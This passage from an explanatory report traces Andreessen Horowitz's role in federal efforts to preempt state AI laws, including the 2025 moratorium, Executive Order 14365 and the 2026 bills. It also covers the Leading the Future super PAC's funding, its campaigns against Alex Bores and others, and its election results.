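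Supporters of the moratorium mostly objected to a patchwork of state laws. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025) that Washington should set the rules because AI "doesn't understand state borders". Cruz's committee warned of states "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser, called the moratorium the "correct small government position". Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who also favors small government, disagreed. He thought it was federal overreach that would end useful experiments by the states.

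The main weakness in the supporters' case was that neither chamber's version of the moratorium included a national standard. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such a standard would help smaller companies, which may be true. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called preemption unacceptable until Congress had passed strong safety rules. Matt Perault of a16z had argued in February that a pause would give a national approach time to form. But a pause might have hindered one, because companies already free of state rules would have had less reason to accept federal ones.

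### What a16z did for the moratorium

On June 25, as the ban came under threat, Andreessen shared posts on X in favor of it. Palmer Luckey, founder of the a16z-backed weapons maker Anduril, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined the campaign the same day. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group a16z had helped to found, pressed senators directly. Bloomberg Government reported that the ban was a top priority for Meta, other big technology companies and venture firms such as a16z. It also reported that companies largely left the lobbying for it to trade associations such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

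Andreessen Horowitz clearly wanted the moratorium and campaigned for it, but the claim that the firm originated it is an inference, mostly from the timing of Perault's essay. A bipartisan House task force had discussed a moratorium earlier, and Bloomberg credited AI leaders as a group with persuading Republicans to adopt it.

### The defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, which makes it a convenient place to attach measures that might not pass alone. By November 2025, Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were leading an effort to add preemption of some state AI laws to the bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). They mainly wanted to stop new rules in New York and California. Trump publicly backed the effort on November 18.

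a16z's part here is better documented than its part in the moratorium. A senior Republican aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, was the first person outside government whom officials called about the plan. By the aide's account, McCune supported it at once and helped to coordinate Sacks, Scalise and Cruz. The account, from one unnamed source, makes McCune a coordinator. It doesn't establish that he wrote the provision, and Sacks had favored preemption since at least June.

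The attempt failed in December. Birnbaum and Seddiq give no reason, but the number of votes required was probably a large part of it. A defense bill ordinarily needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so preemption would have needed Democratic support. In July it had failed even though Republican votes alone would have been enough. Its backers seem to have bet that opponents would not hold up a military bill over AI, but such a fight could also have delayed a bill that Republican leaders wanted passed.

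### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a policy of keeping America dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It tells federal officials to act against state laws that conflict with that policy:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging such laws. Possible grounds include interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations.
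- **A list of targets.** The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- **Federal money.** States with onerous laws lose access to BEAD funds beyond those for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider whether they can withhold discretionary grants unless a state agrees not to enforce its AI laws.
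- **Agency rules.** The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- **Legislation.** Sacks and Kratsios must draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), and a state's own purchase and use of AI, but only from the bill that Sacks and Kratsios were to draft. The task force could still sue over a child safety law, and Commerce could still list one as onerous.

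The executive order does not cancel any state law, because it directs federal officials and does not bind state legislatures or courts. Preemption still requires a federal statute or a rule that an agency made under powers Congress gave it, and any suit the task force brings will succeed only if a judge agrees. The president's power over grants is also limited, because Congress sets the terms of federal spending. In July the Senate refused to make BEAD money depend on state AI laws, and five months later the president used the order to try to attach a similar condition without a new statute.

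A source close to the White House told Birnbaum and Seddiq of Bloomberg that a16z helped the administration draft the order. The Revolving Door Project repeats the claim but cites Bloomberg for it, so it adds no independent support. The order's text is consistent with the claim. It says that a patchwork of state laws burdens "start-ups" in particular and that some states regulate beyond their borders, an argument a16z had published in September. But Justice Department lawyers could have made the Commerce Clause argument without a16z's help, and Republicans had complained about a patchwork for months. It seems likely that the firm advised on the order, but how much of the text came from a16z is unknown.

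### What the order had achieved by December 2026

The task force's clearest target was Colorado, the only state the order names. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled on the challenges by xAI and the Justice Department, Governor Jared Polis replaced the state's AI law with one that focuses on notifying consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration got much of what it wanted, but it is hard to tell how much the lawsuits contributed, because Colorado had already amended the law once.

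The order called for a policy statement from the FTC by mid-March, but the commission voted only on July 1 to seek comment on a draft. The draft suggests that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Sequeira pointed out that Colorado's law was already gone by the time of the vote. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement isn't a binding rule, so a judge would still have to accept the preemption theory.

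In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people. A federal judge was then weighing whether to block the ban, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The case was awkward for the administration because concern for laws like this one had helped to defeat the moratorium. Banning a harmful use of AI is also roughly what a16z's December roadmap would leave to the states.

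The threat to withhold federal money has had less effect. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's preemption efforts, published in late November, names no state that had lost broadband funds over its AI laws. It also leaves open whether the task force or the FTC will produce a court ruling before Congress passes a law. Meanwhile, states kept legislating. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, although Birnbaum and Seddiq report that lobbying by a16z and other technology companies had greatly weakened it.

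### Preemption in Congress in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for, again asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In February, two congressional aides had told Birnbaum and Seddiq that leading Republicans were using a16z's roadmap as a starting point for a bill.

The bipartisan draft that appeared on June 4 only partly resembled the roadmap. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the 269-page Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That was close to a16z's distinction between development and use, and much narrower than the ten-year moratorium. But the draft would also have required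 large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year, far more than the basic disclosures a16z had proposed.

Even this version drew opposition from two sides whose support Trahan needed. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

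On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would have kept their general laws, protections for minors, and rules for companies and people who use AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising developers "clear rules of the road". By mid-September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

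In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies cited incidents with AI agents over the summer and asked the Senate for binding federal standards as a floor that states could exceed. On November 19, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act built on that idea. Under "floor preemption", the federal law overrides only state laws that protect people less than it does. Startups would still face stricter rules in some states than in others, which is the patchwork that a16z had spent 2025 trying to end. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking.

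Two more bills followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note that neither these two bills nor the revised FRONTIER Act would preempt stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, and add that MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach to advanced models into law.

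Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, and no federal statute broadly preempted state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad moratorium unlikely for at least two years. They could not enact federal minimum standards of their own without Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

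## The Leading the Future super PAC

On August 25, 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, a16z and several other technology investors announced a network of political groups called Leading the Future. It started with more than $100 million in promised donations. Besides a16z, SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists these backers:

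- Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, whose wife Anna also gave;
- Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir;
- the startup investor Ron Conway;
- Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run the network. They planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio before moving on to the 2026 congressional elections, according to Particle News. The group's press release, quoted in Fortune (2025), promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China lead in AI, as well as "those who support that agenda".

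### How the network's parts differ

Early reports said the network would make campaign donations, but a federal super PAC may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It can buy its own advertising for or against them, and it can pass money to other super PACs. A complaint by the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that wants stricter campaign finance rules, describes how the parts fit together:

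- **Leading the Future** is the main super PAC. It collects the large donations, and by late April 2026 it had bought no election ads of its own.
- **Think Big** and **American Mission** are super PACs that buy the ads. Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans.
- **American Mission Florida** is a state committee that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor.
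- **Build American AI** is a nonprofit that promotes the AI industry to the public. Unlike the super PACs, it doesn't have to name its donors. WIRED reported in May 2026 that it was paying lifestyle influencers to promote American AI and portray Chinese AI as a threat.

### The Fairshake model

The network copies Fairshake, a super PAC that crypto companies and investors fund and that Vlasto used to advise. a16z was one of Fairshake's largest donors and gave it $25 million in May 2024. Fairshake supports pro-crypto candidates in both parties and spends heavily against a few opponents to deter other politicians from backing crypto regulation.

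Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who led the Senate Banking Committee and lost his seat in 2024. Fairshake took credit for his defeat, although Ohio also voted for Trump by a wide margin. Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto company Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency.

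Fairshake also advertises a very high win rate, which is raised by races its candidates were already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in 2026 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending small amounts on likely winners rewards allies and also raises the win rate.

The super PAC model probably suits crypto better than AI. Few voters have strong views on crypto regulation, so a super PAC can spend on it without provoking much reaction. By 2026 many voters were angry about data centers and worried about their jobs. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that AI companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center buildout.

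### What the founders gave

Published totals for Leading the Future vary widely because some count money announced and others count money received. The network's announcements also include its affiliated groups, while the two right-hand columns of the table below cover only the main super PAC unless noted.

| Date | Announced | Received | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over $100 million | – | – |
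| End of 2025 | $125 million | about $50 million | – |
| Early 2026 | over $140 million | about $75 million | $51 million |
| End of June 2026 | – | over $75 million | $31.5 million |
| After the November election | – | – | just over $20 million (whole network) |

Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The main super PAC raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from the two men and their firm, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). These contributions total $50 million, about two-thirds of what the super PAC had received by then and about fourteen times what a16z spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The Brockmans gave $25 million between them, and Perplexity gave $100,000.

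The Campaign Legal Center lists $25 million from each founder and another $50 million from a16z itself. These are probably the same gifts counted twice. Without the firm's $50 million, the listed donations come to $75.1 million, which fits the more than $75 million that KERA News (2026) reported that June. Federal rules often attribute a partnership's donation to its partners as well as to the partnership, which could explain the double entry. For the same reason, the filings may not make clear whether the money was the firm's or the founders' own.

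Some of the gap between the sums announced and received may be money held by Build American AI, whose finances are mostly private. Some of it was probably never paid, since Greg Brockman decided against giving a second $25 million. The main super PAC also seems to have raised very little in the spring of 2026. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), it had $51 million at the end of March, sent $20 million to Think Big and American Mission, and had $31.5 million left at the end of June.

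### Public First, the rival network

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Public First supports stronger AI safeguards and has a similar structure to its rival, with one super PAC for each party, a third that supports both, and a nonprofit called Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of the super PACs.

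Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). It doesn't disclose its donors either, and it sent nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC that spring. Voters could therefore see which group in either network paid for an ad, but not always who had given the group the money.

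The two sides' positions on preemption are closer than their advertising suggests. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal approach to AI's dangers. Vlasto wants a single national framework but denies that his group opposes all state laws. They disagree mostly about how much a federal law should require before it replaces state laws.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

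Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Bores lost on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

The two AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis of election filings for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, puts Public First's spending supporting him at about $15 million, but Sledge's total implies about $13 million. The lower figure seems more likely, since Public First's Democratic super PAC received about $13.3 million from its affiliates that quarter. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40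 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

Bores lost even though the AI networks spent more supporting him than opposing him. Leading the Future may still have reduced his vote, but the result is poor evidence that voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centers. Democrats who wanted strict AI rules could therefore vote for either man and choose between them on other grounds.

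Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favors AI safety laws, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, but Calvin was on Bores's side of the issue, and candidates often poll badly before voters know who they are. Public First's ads would also have raised Bores's support. Nobody can say how he would have done if both networks had stayed out.

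When Axios asked Vlasto for comment on the result, he said the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

### The November results

Outside the Bores race, Leading the Future did well in the primaries. CNBC found in early July that 25 of the 28 candidates the super PAC had supported had won. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., a former Illinois congressman, had lost. As with Fairshake, it is hard to judge the super PAC's influence from this count without knowing how many of the 25 would have won anyway.

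Voters also may not have known that these ads had anything to do with AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who won his party's nomination. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Such an ad can help elect a congressman friendly to the industry, but his victory doesn't show that voters share the industry's views.

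Leading the Future became much more cautious in the general election. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on those races, although the network reported $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED's reporting in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

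Most of the candidates it had supported in closely fought races lost:

- **South Carolina, Senate.** American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. The Democrat Annie Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Stan links both super PACs to Leading the Future, but Sataua links only American Mission to it.
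- **Montana, 1st District.** American Mission spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint, a Republican, who conceded.
- **North Carolina, 1st District.** The network spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. She lost in November to Don Davis, the Democratic incumbent.
- **Florida, 25th District.** Think Big spent about $260,000 on Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic incumbent, who won. Public First had spent more than three times as much on his Republican opponent.

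Public First also lost some contests, including the Florida race. It spent $960,000 on an Alabama Republican who won his primary and then lost in November. In Colorado, however, it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, who lost (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

AI money does not explain all of these defeats. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Republicans in close races lost for many reasons. The strongest evidence that the industry's support hurt a candidate comes from South Carolina, where the opponent used that support as a line of attack in her campaign. The attack was probably effective, since voters around the country rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

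The threat the model depends on also weakened when Sherrod Brown won his return to the Senate, even though crypto groups had spent $64 million to stop him. Politicians deciding whether to oppose a wealthy industry now had an example of someone who had done so successfully.

### The complaint about Delaware companies

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission were hiding whom they paid. Think Big had sent 96.8 percent of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent 94.4 percent to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025, gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website.

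A super PAC must report who receives its money, but it can usually hire a real advertising firm without listing everyone that firm pays. The complaint argues that this exception doesn't apply here because the two companies weren't independent businesses and merely passed the money on. As evidence, it notes that American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for services as different as television ads, text messages and banking fees, and that Summit Ridge's only other known political client was American Mission Florida.

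That makes the arrangement look suspicious, but the complaint is only an accusation. It concerns who the super PACs paid; the donors' names were already public. The complaint covered about $10.5 million. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to The Intercept's analysis as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

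### Disagreements with allies

Leading the Future annoyed the White House, NBC News reported in October 2025 under a headline that included the words "slap in the face". This was probably because the group planned to help some Democrats in an election that would decide control of Congress. Policy was probably not the problem, since the Wall Street Journal had reported at the launch that the group would mostly agree with David Sacks. Sacks later backed a separate organization, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda.

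The group also accepted some state regulation. It endorsed the final version of the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to reduce its penalties and reporting duties and bring it closer to California's law. It kept spending against Bores, largely because he had wanted the stronger version. In Illinois, it supported an AI safety bill, while the American Innovators Network, another group that a16z had helped to start, criticized the bill.

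Leading the Future and the American Innovators Network have different supporters, which may explain the difference. Leading the Future also relied on money from OpenAI's president, and a large developer loses little from a state law that resembles one it already follows. The American Innovators Network represents startups, which have more reason to resist each new law.

### The charge of intimidation

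Critics say Leading the Future exists to frighten politicians. The progressive group Demand Progress built a website to track the super PAC's spending, and Common Dreams, reporting on the site, wrote that the super PAC's creators meant it to oust the industry's critics and protect the industry's allies. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that Bores would have had little effect on federal AI law as a new member of Congress, and that a major purpose of the AI super PACs on both sides was to send a message to other candidates.

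Moffatt and Vlasto say they want a national framework that creates jobs, protects users and families, and keeps the United States ahead of China. They may well believe in it, but these goals don't answer the critics' complaint about the group's methods. Eight million dollars is a lot to spend on keeping one person out of a 435-member House, and the spending makes more sense if the group also wanted the other members to notice.

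It is harder to tell whether they did. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state senate. Lasher, whose views on AI are close to Bores's, won in New York. Neither was deterred, but legislators who quietly decided not to sponsor an AI bill would be much harder to identify.
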